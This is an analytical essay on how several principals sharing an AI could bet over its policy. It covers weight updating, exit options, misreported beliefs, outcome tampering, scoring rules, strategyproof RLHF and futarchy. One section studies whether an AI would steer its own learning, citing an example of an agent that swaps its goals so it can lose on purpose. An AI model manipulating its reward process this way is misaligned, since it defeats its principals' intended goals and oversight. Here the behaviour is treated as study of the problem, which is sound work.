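When a losing principal can walk away, having inaccurate beliefs no longer means losing everything. In Beker and Espino's model, neither person's consumption ever approaches zero, however wrong their beliefs are, and if both hold fixed beliefs, the weights never settle. Cao (2018), in *Speculation and Financial Wealth Distribution Under Belief Heterogeneity*, similarly finds that people with incorrect beliefs survive if they can't pledge their future non-financial wealth, which would include their wages. A laboratory is in much the same position if it can't pledge its engineers' future work.

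Beker and Espino also offer some evidence from American share prices, though it is indirect because share prices are very different from a treaty over an AI. These prices tend to keep moving in the same direction for a few quarters and to reverse later. Beker and Espino chose one trader's pessimism so that their model matched the first pattern, and the model then came close to the second without further adjustment. Versions without disagreement, or without the right to leave, fit the data less well.

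The minimum weight depends on what a principal *believes* it could get alone. If B sincerely but wrongly thinks its own system would be worth 0.5, the AI has to raise B's weight to 0.37 to keep B from leaving. So a principal that loses weight through overconfidence about the AI's observations can regain some through overconfidence about its own engineers.

### When groups can leave

With three or more principals, the AI also has to satisfy every group that might leave together. The weights have to be in the core at signing, meaning that no group would do better by leaving, but evidence can move them out of it later. So the remaining policy has to pass the same kind of test after every possible history.

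Suppose again that laboratories A and B could leave and build a system with 80 percent of the shared AI's capacity, and that none of the three could do anything alone. Evidence that favours C has changed the weights to 0.3 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.55 for C. A and B together now get about 27 percent of the AI's time, so they would leave. To keep them, the AI has to give them 80 percent of its time. The least disruptive way to do this is to keep A's weight at twice B's, which gives A 64 percent of the time, B 16 percent and C 20 percent. C's weight falls to 0.27, so C gains very little from its better predictions.

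The division between A and B still reflects how well each predicted. Bold finds in *Implications of Endogenous Group Formation for Efficient Risk-Sharing* that this is typical when groups can threaten to leave. When only individuals can leave, a person about to leave gets exactly what they could get alone, regardless of their past. A group could divide its gains in many ways, so the efficient agreement can use the division closest to the members' previous weights.

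Genicot and Ray (2003), in *Group Formation in Risk-Sharing Arrangements*, count a group's threat to leave as credible only if the group would itself hold together after leaving. For example, if A and B's new system would sit in A's building and A could lock B out, B would have no reason to go. Bold reports that, even with this restriction, Genicot and Ray proved that there is a limit to the size of a stable group. Bold and Broer, in *Risk Sharing in Village Economies Revisited*, compared the theory with data from rural India and found that the largest groups that could survive were much smaller than a typical village.

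A few households can insure each other nearly as well as a whole village can, so they lose little by leaving. A few laboratories might not be able to build a comparable AI on their own, in which case a larger group of principals could hold together.

### What a leaving laboratory can take with it

To get its 0.3 alone, B would need its own copy of the model and 9 percent of the chips to run it on. If each laboratory held a full copy and half of the chips, each could get 0.707 alone, which is as much as an even split would give it, so they couldn't bet at all. Splitting the encrypted model among the founders, as Forethought proposes, would make leaving less attractive and, as a side effect, allow larger bets.

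Forethought would also give each founder a kill switch, which makes A's alternative worse without improving B's, because B could deprive A of the shared AI too. If A could also get only 0.3 without the shared AI, B might demand that they apply Nash's bargaining rule again, which would return them to an even split and cancel the bet. Ligon and colleagues describe a defence against this kind of demand. The agreement can specify that a household that breaks it will afterwards get only just enough to keep that household from leaving. The other household is then already getting as much as it can, so it has no reason to renegotiate. An AI could apply such a rule automatically, as long as B couldn't change its instructions.

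Control of the instructions is the most dangerous of these powers. If A alone could rewrite them, it could take all of the AI's time whenever it liked, which would be worth 1 to it, so no agreement that gave B anything would be safe. The laboratories could require both to consent to any change, but then whichever one benefited from an error could refuse to correct it.

It would also be risky for the laboratories to give up the right to leave. In the table, making it impossible to leave raises each laboratory's expected payoff from 0.889 to 0.906. But suppose the AI might turn out to be faulty and worth nothing to either laboratory, while a laboratory free to leave would still get 0.3. If the chance of a fault is more than about 5 percent, both would rather keep the right to leave.

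The two laboratories can avoid most of this trade-off with an off switch that needs consent from both. They would both use it if the AI were useless to both, but the winner of a bet would never let the loser use it to escape. The switch doesn't help when only one of them thinks something has gone wrong. After a fire, A might claim that the AI had misread its sensors, and B might reply that A only wanted to get out of a bet it had lost. Independent engineers could find out whether there had been a fire, but they would find it much harder to judge whether A's estimate of one in a thousand had been reasonable when it signed. A bad estimate is the mistake A would most want to undo.

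## Can a principal gain weight by misreporting beliefs or steering outcomes?

Laboratory A may have put the chance of a fire at one in a thousand without believing it. The AI can't see what a principal believes, so it applies the formula to whatever prior each one reports. An anonymous reviewer of the 2018 paper by Desai and colleagues thought principals still had no reason to lie, because a false model predicts badly and loses weight, so the rule "eliminates the problem of cheating". Critch was less confident in his 2017 paper, which lists six open problems in what he judged to be increasing order of difficulty. The fifth is *incentive compatibility*, which means that each participant does best by being honest. He thought principals might inflate their outside options, and might also alter their reported beliefs to exaggerate how much the AI's decisions affect them.

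The cake example shows that Critch was right to worry.

### Understating confidence

Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and Bob honestly reports that he is 90 percent sure of green. Alice is 90 percent sure of red but can report anything. The table shows what the robot does and what each of them expects, given their own true beliefs.

| Alice's reported chance of red | If red | If green | Alice expects | Bob expects |
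|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Bob gets the cake | Split | 2 | 21 |
| 5% to 20% | Split | Split | 20 | 20 |
| 20% to 55% | Alice gets the cake | Split | 29 | 18 |
| Above 55% | Alice gets the cake | Bob gets the cake | 27 | 27 |

If Alice reports 50 percent, she still gets all of a red cake and also gets half of a green one. Her expectation rises from 27 to 29, while Bob's falls from 27 to 18, below the 20 he would get if the robot always split the cake.

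Alice's lie changes how the robot weighs her gain against Bob's loss. If the robot splits a green cake instead of giving it all to Bob, he loses 10 units of utility and Alice gains 20. Bob's loss counts for 9, because he thinks green is 90 percent likely. If Alice says that green has a 10 percent chance, her gain counts for only 2, and Bob gets the whole cake. If she says 50 percent, her gain counts for 10, and the robot splits it. The lie makes her seem reluctant to bet, so the robot offers her better odds, much as a buyer can get a better price by hiding how much she wants a house.

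A false report lowers the weight Alice expects by her true beliefs, from 0.82 if she is honest to 0.79 if she reports 50 percent. But she needs only two thirds of the weight to get the whole cake, and after a red cake she still has 5/6, so the weight she gives up would not have gotten her any more cake.

In other cases, lying also raises a principal's expected weight. If Bob thought red and green equally likely, Alice's expected weight would be 0.595 if she was honest and 0.6 if she claimed to be certain of red. But if she made that claim and the cake turned out to be green, her weight would fall to zero permanently.

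The robot can divide the cake in only three ways, but the same problem arises when laboratories A and B can divide the AI's time in any proportion. If A gives an event a 90 percent chance and B gives it a 10 percent chance, each expects 0.906 a year when both report honestly. If A instead reports 50 percent, A expects 0.931 and B expects 0.806.

Choosing the weights after the reports doesn't prevent misreporting either. Suppose Alice and Bob apply Nash's bargaining rule to their reported beliefs, and will split the cake if they fail to agree. Honest reports give each of them 27. If Alice reports 50 percent, she gets about 28.3 and Bob gets 21.3. Bob still prefers that to splitting the cake, so he accepts the agreement.

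To gain from misreporting, Alice needs to know roughly what Bob believes. If he were only 70 percent sure of green, her reporting 50 percent would make the robot split every cake, and she would get 20 instead of the 27 she could get by being honest. Critch and Russell's theorem avoids the problem of misreporting by assuming that the principals already know each other's beliefs.

Lying also loses a principal more weight over a long series of predictions. A principal that reports 50 percent whenever it believes 90 expects to lose about 0.37 nats per observation. If a rival honestly reported 90 percent, the liar's share of the weight would typically fall from half to 2 percent in about 11 observations. The reviewer's argument is therefore stronger for frequent, routine forecasts than for a single large question, such as whether a neighbouring country will attack.

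### When both principals lie

Bob can understate his confidence too. If he and Alice each claim their own colour is only 45 percent likely, the robot splits every cake, and neither can do better by changing only their own report. Each gets 20 instead of 27 because both tried to get better terms on a bet they both wanted.

Economists have studied the same problem in bargaining, and Critch suggests starting from their work. In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation of a good, where either might value it more. They proved that, without outside money, no procedure can make both of them honest, leave both willing to take part, and complete the sale exactly when the buyer values the good more. Their theorem is about a sale for money, so it doesn't directly cover a bet over a robot's policy. But principals who want honest reports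 should expect to give something up for them, such as part of the gain from betting.

### Making a prediction come true

Alice can also change what the robot sees. Suppose she and Bob have both reported honestly, and she can paint the cake red before the robot looks at it. The bet is worth 27 to her and a guaranteed red cake is worth 30, so painting pays if it costs her less than 3 units of utility. More generally, a principal that can guarantee its own prediction gains by doing so when the cost is less than

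(1 − p)(W − L),

where p is the chance that the prediction would have come true anyway, W is what the principal gets if it is right, and L is what it gets if it is wrong.

A confident and honest Alice therefore has little reason to paint the cake. She has more reason if she also lies about her beliefs. Suppose she agrees with Bob that red has only a 10 percent chance. Honest reports would lead the robot to split every cake, which is worth 20 to her. If she claims to be 90 percent sure of red and then paints the cake, she gets 30, so she gains as long as painting lowers her utility by less than 10. A penalty would help deter her. If painting itself doesn't lower her utility but she gets no cake when caught, she gains only if the chance of being caught is below one third. For the confident and honest Alice, the limit is one tenth.

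The same calculation applies to match-fixing. A gambler can bribe a goalkeeper to raise the chance of winning a bet, and the bribe is worth most at long odds, when the gambler would probably lose without it.

Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) describes what may be a real case of painting the cake. French police were investigating it in April 2026. A trader on the betting site Polymarket staked $119 that the temperature in Paris would pass 64 degrees Fahrenheit on April 15. A weather sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport then recorded an unusual spike that no other station in the area recorded, and the trader made a profit of $21,398. Other users suspected that someone had heated the sensor with a lighter or a battery-powered hair dryer, either of which would have cost far less than the winnings.

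The laboratories' disagreement about fire also involves long odds. A fire in A's data centre would raise B's utility from about 0.70 a year to almost 1 for as long as the agreement lasted. B therefore has a strong reason to start one, or at least to say nothing about a wiring fault it has noticed.

A principal may be able to gain weight without tampering with anything if the AI observes what that principal does. The formula gives a principal credit for predicting its own actions, though not for predicting the AI's. Suppose A leaves a lamp on or off each night in view of the AI's camera, following a schedule that A has written into its prior, while B's prior gives each possibility 50 percent. The ratio of A's weight to B's doubles every night. If they started with equal weights, A has more than 99 percent of the total after a week. B could protect itself by copying A's forecasts for everything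 that A controls, if A has to disclose them before B signs.

Filan suggested to Critch that an AI that rewarded people for what they knew would also reward insider trading or fooling others, and that this would not be stable. Critch agreed and said his work on the formula had not really addressed the problem.

### Would the AI steer the outcome itself?

An AI that follows the formula has no reason to shift the weights for their own sake. It acts as if the weights were its probabilities for two hypotheses, and no one can expect evidence to move their own probabilities in a particular direction. With equal weights, the robot gives red a probability of

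0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

It therefore expects Alice's weight to become 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability, for an average of 0.5, her current weight. (Alice expects an average of 0.82 because she uses her own probability for red.) If the robot painted the cake itself, the weights wouldn't move, because Alice and Bob would both predict that a cake painted red will look red. When Alice secretly paints it, the weights move because Bob didn't allow for that in his prior.

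In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) call a learning process *unriggable* if the agent's actions can't change what it expects to learn on average. Their example of a riggable process is a child who will take up whichever career a parent recommends. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the child can choose a career by choosing which parent to ask.

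An agent can still gain by manipulating an unriggable process. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to want its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals, so that it will want the other side to win. The chance that it ends up wanting white to win is one half either way, but the agent prefers to swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stronger property. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the goal depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can't alter.

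Critch's formula has the stronger property if the principals fix their priors and utility functions at signing. An AI that kept asking the principals what they believed might be in the child's position, because it could choose whom to ask and when.

Even if the principals' priors are fixed, the robot has a reason to find out the cake's colour. Alice and Bob each expect 7 more units of utility from the bet than from splitting the cake, so the robot would sacrifice up to 7 units of each one's utility to learn the colour. Stiglitz and Wilson were willing to ruin a pillow to settle a bet about its filling for a similar reason.

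### Paying for honest forecasts

A *proper scoring rule* gives a forecaster the best expected score for an honest report. One such rule sets the penalty at the square of the forecast's error. If Alice believes red is 90 percent likely and reports that, her penalty is 0.01 if the cake is red and 0.81 if it is green, so she expects a penalty of 0.09. If she reports 50 percent instead, she expects 0.25.

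To keep Alice honest, the penalty must outweigh the 2 units of utility she gains by lying. Her smallest useful lie is to report just under 55 percent, which raises her expected penalty by 0.35², or 0.1225. Each point of penalty must therefore reduce her utility by at least 2/0.1225, or about 16.3 units. The designer can't calculate this figure without knowing how much she values cake.

Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, finds the same difficulty more generally. In his example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park unless rain is likely, in which case she will rent a banquet hall whose owner is related to the weather forecaster. An ordinary scoring rule may not stop the forecaster from exaggerating the chance of rain. Boutilier shows how to add a payment that offsets the forecaster's interest in the decision, but the mayor has to know how large that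 interest is. If she knows it only roughly, she can limit the incentive to lie but generally can't remove it. The payments need to be most sensitive to the forecast near the probability at which the decision changes, which is 55 percent in Alice's case.

Scoring rules can also strengthen the incentive to steer outcomes. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on these rules assumes that a forecast doesn't affect the event, an assumption McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956. If Alice can paint the cake, she can report 100 percent for red and make it true. At 16.3 units a point, this spares her an expected penalty of about 1.5 units, which raises the most she would give up to paint the cake from 3 units to 4.5.

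A forecast may also change the outcome merely because people respond to it. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) finds that proper scoring rules no longer guarantee accurate forecasts in that case. For yes-or-no questions, the designer can choose a rule that brings the forecast as close to accurate as they like. With three or more outcomes, no rule can guarantee this.

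### Paying in weight

The principals could instead build the reward for honesty into the weights. Computer scientists have studied programs that combine several experts' forecasts and give more weight to the experts who do well. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (2017) gives the 2018 reviewer some support by showing that experts who want a high weight have no reason to lie under standard programs that use squared errors.

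That result treats each expert's weight separately. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, object that influence depends on an expert's *share* of the weight. Suppose one expert thinks an event has a 50 percent chance and at least two others say it is impossible. If the event happens, the others lose weight, and the first expert's remaining weight becomes a larger share of the total. The first expert therefore gains by reporting more than 50 percent.

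Freeman and colleagues propose a rule in which each expert stakes a fixed fraction of its weight, at most half, on every forecast and gains or loses weight according to how its squared error compares with the weighted average. An expert that cares about its weight in the next round does best by reporting its beliefs honestly. The limit on stakes also means that no expert can lose more than half its weight on one bad forecast.

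Under this rule, Alice's weight after a red cake is at most 0.6, against Bob's 0.4. The robot still splits the cake, so Alice gains nothing by lying or painting it, but she and Bob also lose the chance to bet cake on its color, and get 20 each. If they staked all of their weight, an honest Alice would have 0.7 after a red cake, enough to get all of it. But if she reported 70 percent instead of 90, she would have 0.68 after a red cake and 0.38 after a green one. She would then get all of a red cake and half of a green one, an expected 29 again. Honesty is the best way to gain weight under this rule, but not always the best way to get cake.

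Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, extend the guarantee of honest reporting to experts who care about their influence in every future round. Before each new forecast, their program randomly assigns each past event to one expert and may give that expert a penalty point, which is more likely the larger the expert's error on that event. It then follows the expert with the fewest points. Over time it does nearly as well as the best single expert. But the honesty guarantee assumes that experts believe the events are unrelated, and that they care about how often the program chooses them, not about what anyone does with their forecasts.

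### Raters who lie

The people who train chatbots by comparing answers can also gain by lying. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) examined the version of Zhong and colleagues' method that maximizes the raters' average utility. In the worst case, one dishonest rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, one rater disagrees strongly with all the others and exaggerates a preference about a feature of the answers that nobody, including that rater, really cares about. Maximin training is also vulnerable to dishonest raters.

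They also prove that any method that makes honesty the best policy for each of k raters, whatever the others do, achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average utility in the worst case. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which a voting rule that no voter can manipulate must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options.

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this limit by assuming that the AI can adjust each feature of its behaviour independently. Their method estimates how much each rater values each feature and then uses the median, with an allowance for error. A rater who is above the median can't raise it by exaggerating. Some incentive to lie remains, but it shrinks as each rater supplies more comparisons. This could work well for a chatbot with thousands of raters, but it would give two states little protection, because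 the median of two numbers is normally their midpoint, which either state could move.

These raters misreport what they want, and their weights don't depend on predictions. Kleine Buening and colleagues mention a scheme by Hao and Duan that is closer to bet-settling, since it shifts weight toward the most accurate rater over time. But the scheme assumes raters care about the AI's estimate of the reward and not about what the AI then does.

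### Beliefs shown by behaviour

Critch suggests that an AI should probably learn the principals' priors rather than require the principals to write them down. For example, it could look at how much fire insurance laboratory A bought before the negotiations began. Such choices show how much a principal would give up for a benefit in one future rather than another. An observer can't always separate beliefs from tastes this way, but the formula doesn't require that, because it multiplies the two together.

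Past behaviour is good evidence only if the principal didn't expect the AI to use it. Once A knows that its insurance will count as evidence, it can buy a policy it doesn't want, and A benefits if the premium is less than what it gains from the false impression. The method does make lying more expensive, which may deter small lies.

### Choosing what to score

The principals could guard against steering by letting the weights respond only to events that none of them controls. Betting markets have begun to advertise this feature. *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* (Gil, 2026) describes an agreement for the betting site Kalshi to settle some of its weather bets using The Weather Company's data. People can do little to influence the weather, and it is much harder to trade on with inside knowledge.

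The Paris case shows that when a single sensor decides a bet on a city's temperature, someone can win by changing the sensor's reading without changing the city's temperature. Polymarket responded by switching to a sensor at another airport, but an AI could compare several sensors and ignore one that disagreed with the rest. Critch's formula scores what the AI observes, so Alice could gain as much weight by putting a red filter over the robot's camera as by painting the cake.

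This defence doesn't stop principals from misreporting their beliefs, since Alice could understate her confidence about tomorrow's rain as easily as about the cake. It would also rule out many of the bets that principals most want to make, such as a bet between two states on whether one of them will break a treaty, because that state controls the outcome.

For events like that, the principals can reduce the stakes. If the robot settles the bet with probability one half and otherwise splits the cake, an honest Alice expects 23.5 without painting and 25 with it. She then gains from painting only if its disutility to her is less than 1.5, half the previous threshold.

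## Can shared values be kept separate from contested beliefs?

Alice and Bob could stop the robot from betting altogether by agreeing on a weight for each of their utilities, combining their beliefs into a single forecast, and having the robot maximize the weighted sum according to that forecast. A mistake about the cake's colour would then make the forecast worse, but it wouldn't affect who gets the cake. But the robot would sometimes overrule a preference that Alice and Bob share.

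### Why averaging conflicts with unanimity

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, describe two gentlemen who are considering a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing at −5. If each is 85 percent sure that he will win, each expects

0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10,

so both want to fight. But if we average their beliefs, each has an even chance of winning, and if we average their utilities, the duel is worth −2 whoever wins. A group that averaged both would call off a duel that both men want.

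Other ways of combining beliefs and values have the same problem. *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979) considers a group whose beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, and whose values depend only on their values. It proves that if the group adopts any belief that all its members share, and its choices are Pareto optimal, then it must take its beliefs from a single member, called a dictator.

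Suppose Alice is 90 percent sure that a cake is red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it is green. A gamble would gain Alice 1 unit of utility if the cake is red and lose her 8.9 if it is green, while Bob would get a tiny benefit either way. Both favour this gamble, so the group must accept it. If Alice's utility has any weight, the group must therefore put the chance of red at about 90 percent or more. A second gamble swaps the two people and the two colours. By the same reasoning, if Bob's utility has any weight, the group must put the chance of red at about 10 percent or less. The group can't do both, so it has to give either Alice's or Bob's utility a weight of zero.

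In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, Mongin (1995) reaches a similar result and shows that even dictatorship fails under a stronger condition. If the dictator is indifferent between two options and someone else prefers one of them, the condition requires the group to side with that person, but a group that follows the dictator's ranking would be indifferent too. An earlier version of the paper, Mongin (1993), notes that the conflict can disappear if everyone has the same utilities or the same probabilities.

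Critch and Russell's formula avoids the problem because it uses each principal's own probabilities and never combines them into a group belief. It can therefore respect every preference the principals share, including their preference for the bet.

### Respecting only some agreements

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler think the group shouldn't have to approve the duel, because the two men agree to it only through spurious unanimity. They call an option a *lottery* if everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome, and require the group to follow its members' preferences only between lotteries. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the group must be too.

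This weaker condition holds exactly when the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted average of theirs. The result for utility is Harsanyi's theorem again. The result for beliefs is more surprising, and its proof starts with a coin that everyone considers fair. A prize on heads and a prize on tails are then equally good for every member, so the group must also treat them as equally good, which means that it considers the coin fair too. Extending this argument to other events shows that the group's probability for an event can depend only on the probabilities its members give it, and that the relationship must be linear. (The proof assumes that each person can divide any event into smaller events of whatever probability is needed.)

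The theorem doesn't determine the size of the weights, and without further conditions some of them can be zero or negative. It also doesn't require the weights on beliefs to match the weights on utilities. For example, two states could give their interests equal weight and still rely mostly on one state's earthquake forecasts.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler had a political reason to welcome the result. If combining everyone's preferences were impossible, a government with a narrow majority might feel excused from trying to represent the minority.

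However, people can agree on a probability and still have different evidence. Suppose a cake is equally likely to be red, green or blue. Alice learns that it isn't green, and Bob learns that it isn't blue. Each now gives red a probability of one half, and so does any weighted average of their beliefs, although their combined evidence shows that the cake is red. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) criticizes the lottery condition because it can force a group to follow a shared preference that everyone would abandon after pooling their evidence. So principals who average their beliefs still need to share their evidence first.

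### One forecast and fixed priorities

For the original cake, averaging Alice's and Bob's beliefs with equal weights gives red a probability of 50 percent, and the robot always splits the cake. Alice and Bob get 20 each instead of the 27 that each expected from the bet. If the alternative to signing were the fight, both would refuse to sign.

The averaged forecast makes no difference in this case, because neither of them cares about the colour. It matters in decisions such as whether to buy fire protection, and there the AI can learn whose forecasts to trust. Let v₁ and v₂ be *trust weights*, which say how much each principal's prior counts in the shared forecast. After a history h, the AI gives an event e the probability

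[v₁P₁(h)P₁(e | h) + v₂P₂(h)P₂(e | h)] / [v₁P₁(h) + v₂P₂(h)].

If the AI starts from the averaged prior and updates by Bayes' rule, it comes to place more trust in the principal whose predictions come true. Priority shifts the same way in Critch and Russell's formula, but here the priority weights stay where the principals set them.

Suppose laboratory A puts the chance of a fire in its data centre at one in a thousand a year, and B puts it at one in fifty. With equal trust weights, these estimates average to 1.05 percent. If there is a fire, A's trust weight falls from 0.5 to 0.048, and the estimate for the next year rises to about 1.9 percent. A's priority weight stays at 0.5, so A keeps its claim on the AI's time when it needs that time most, whereas it would lose that claim under the efficient policy.

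The AI has to update the trust weights, not just average the principals' latest opinions. Suppose Alice and Bob see evidence that is nine times as likely if the cake is red as if it is not. Alice's estimate that the cake is red rises from 90 to about 99 percent, and Bob's rises from 10 to 50 percent. The AI's estimate rises from 50 to 90 percent, but a plain average of Alice's and Bob's new estimates is only 74 percent.

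Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, avoids this discrepancy with a *geometric* average, which multiplies the members' probabilities together, each raised to a power, and rescales the results to add up to one. In this example, the robot gets 90 percent whether it averages before or after the evidence. Dietrich proves that, under modest conditions, only this way of combining beliefs lets a group both maximize expected utility and update by Bayes' rule. The result requires the group to use the same rule before and after the evidence, so it doesn't rule out an ordinary average whose trust weights shift. With a geometric average, a poor forecaster would keep the same weight no matter how many predictions failed, and anyone who gave an event zero probability could force the group's probability to zero.

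Keeping priorities fixed weakens the penalty for lying. Suppose the AI will buy sprinklers for A's data centre with shared money if it estimates the yearly chance of a fire at more than 5 percent. A wants the sprinklers, so it claims the chance is 20 percent. The AI averages this with B's estimate of 2 percent, gets 11 percent, and buys them. After a year without a fire, A's trust weight falls to 0.45, but A still gets half of the AI's time. Under Critch and Russell's formula, the same lie would leave A with a priority weight of 0.45 and 40 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent if A had been honest.

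### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

The principals could also get their forecasts from people with money at stake. *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (Hanson, 2000) proposes a form of government called *futarchy*, in which voters choose the goals and betting markets determine the policies. Two laboratories that share an AI could use it as follows.

1. They vote on a measure of welfare that can be calculated afterwards. Here it is the average of their utilities, on a scale from 0 to 1.
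2. Someone proposes a policy, such as buying the sprinklers.
3. Two markets open, both trading a contract that will pay the measured welfare in dollars. Trades in the first market count only if the AI buys the sprinklers, and trades in the second count only if it doesn't.
4. If the contract costs 72 cents in the first market and 70 cents in the second, traders expect the sprinklers to raise welfare by 0.02, so the AI buys them. Everyone who traded in the second market gets their money back.
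5. A year later, the laboratories measure welfare. If it is 0.74, the contract pays 74 cents, and anyone who bought it for 72 cents makes a profit of 2 cents.

For a country, Hanson would start with a measure based on GDP and let elected representatives add things like leisure, health and the environment. A treaty could commit two countries to each give the other's welfare some weight in their own measure, which amounts to agreeing on priority weights. The price difference must also be clear, and one of his sample rules requires it to be at least twice the gap between buying and selling prices, averaged over each of two consecutive weeks. A second market can veto a policy if traders expect it to do badly by the measure representatives will be using a year later.

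Contested beliefs can easily be written into a statement of values. Representatives who want a road can add a large bonus to the welfare measure for building it, and traders will then have to predict that the road raises measured welfare. Hanson would let courts strike out such terms, but concedes that the public might have to police most of them by treating them as scandalous. Laboratory A could similarly ask for installed sprinklers to count as a value.

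Catastrophes raise another difficulty. If a disaster destroys the market, nobody gets paid, so prices don't reflect that possibility. Hanson suggests the measure could include later estimates of how likely each avoided disaster had been, but these estimates would put contested beliefs back into the measure of value.

### How accurate are the prices?

Hanson bases his case for prediction markets on their record. They came closer to the result than national opinion polls in 451 of 596 comparisons during American presidential elections, and beat Hewlett Packard's official sales forecasts in 6 of 8 cases. *Why prediction markets work* (Siemroth, 2014) cites a 2003 football forecasting contest in which two entries that only copied market prices finished sixth and eighth out of almost 2,000. In Siemroth's model, traders with more money have more reason to research a question, and their trades move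 the price more. The advantage can disappear if the richest traders start with the worst beliefs.

A market price isn't a simple average of beliefs, though. *Aggregation of Information and Beliefs in Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) shows that prices move too little in response to news when traders have different priors and limited money. Suppose Italy and Denmark are in a football final, and traders' initial beliefs about Italy's chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. They then receive news that is nine times as likely if Italy is going to win as if Denmark is. Someone who had considered the teams equal would now give Italy a 90 percent chance, but by the paper's formula the price of a contract on Italy rises only from 50 to 75 cents. Because the contracts are now more expensive, traders who favor Italy can afford fewer, and the price has to stay low enough to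 attract less convinced buyers.

A more serious objection is that prices may reflect what a decision reveals as well as what it causes. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight gives the example of a market on whether nuclear war will occur if an American president declares a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Traders would worry about the no-fly zone itself, but they would also infer that the president was in an aggressive mood and might do other dangerous things, so the price would combine the two effects.

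Letting the market make the decision doesn't necessarily solve this. In another of Dynomight's examples, a market chooses between two coins, and contracts on the chosen coin pay $1 if it lands heads. Coin A has a 60 percent chance of heads. Coin B has a 59 percent chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. A is slightly better, but traders will pay more for B if they expect to learn which kind of coin it is before the market closes. They win if B always lands heads, but if it always lands tails, its price collapses, the market chooses A, and they get their money back.

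Bolton Bailey tested this with a real market. As Dynomight had predicted, traders bid B far above A before learning B's nature, but the prices were right by the close. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that the bias is real and discusses a harder version in which the market may close without warning. If the market is as likely to close before traders learn the truth as after, a fair price for B is about 74 cents, so the market may well close with the worse coin priced higher.

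Hanson replies that the bias occurs only when new information arrives between the time prices form and the decision. Organizers can avoid this by announcing exactly when they will decide and letting people with inside information trade beforehand. If they don't know when they will decide, they can hold a market before each possible moment, with waiting as a third option. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he also recommends randomly rejecting about 5 percent of the proposals the market approves. This gives traders good reason to estimate accurately what happens without a policy, but their estimates of what happens with it may still be biased.

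A stronger remedy is to make some decisions by coin toss and count only the bets on those decisions. Hanson considers this effective but thinks it sacrifices a lot. An AI that makes thousands of small decisions would sacrifice less, since it could randomize a few of them with little harm. But two states are unlikely to randomize a decision as important as how to respond to an attack.

### Thin markets and manipulation

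A market with few traders might approve a bad policy by accident. Hanson points to laboratory experiments in which markets combined information well with only four people trading $4 over four minutes. He also argues that a market with power over important policies would attract more traders, because people on both sides would have a reason to trade. For minor decisions, he would have the market approve a general policy, such as a procedure for choosing where to build stadiums.

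Someone might also try to buy a policy by pushing up its price. Other traders can profit by betting against anyone they know is doing this. If they can't tell how much a manipulator wants to move the price, they will sometimes guess too low and sometimes too high, so on average the manipulator adds noise without shifting the price. The noise also attracts better-informed traders, who expect to win the manipulator's money. Hanson cites laboratory and field studies that support this argument. In one, the economist Colin Camerer placed bets of $500 and $1,000 at racetracks and cancelled them before the race. The odds moved visibly at first, but the net effect was close to zero.

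These are small sums compared with what a government could spend. Hanson's argument holds only if the other traders together have enough money to oppose a manipulator, and he notes that even Bill Gates has little compared with all speculators combined. But a state bargaining over a powerful AI might have far more to spend than the traders in a specialized market.

Traders might also do harm to win a bet. In 2002, an employee of the brokerage PaineWebber bet about $20,000 that its share price would fall, then sabotaged a thousand of its computers, causing $3 million in damage. The share price didn't fall, and the police soon caught him. Hanson takes this as evidence that few people can do enough damage to profit from it, and that far fewer could lower a whole nation's welfare. But when two laboratories share an AI, each supplies half of the welfare being measured. B could lower the price of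 a policy it dislikes by threatening to stop work if the policy passes.

### Trials so far

Online organizations that run on blockchains were the first to try futarchy. MetaDAO, for example, approves a proposal if the price of its own token in the market that assumes approval is high enough relative to the price in the market that assumes rejection. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* warns that people who make proposals can raise the approval price without creating matching value for token holders, for instance by promising to buy many tokens if the proposal passes. The post concludes that such a system needs human reviewers for now.

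In 2025 Optimism, a community that governs a group of linked blockchains, compared futarchy with its usual committee for awarding grants. Forecasters predicted how much the assets deposited with each project would grow over 84 days if the project received 100,000 of Optimism's tokens. According to Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis*, deposits grew more over about three months in the projects that futarchy selected than in the committee's. But the difference came from one outlier, Balancer & Beets, which the committee had ranked just below its cutoff.

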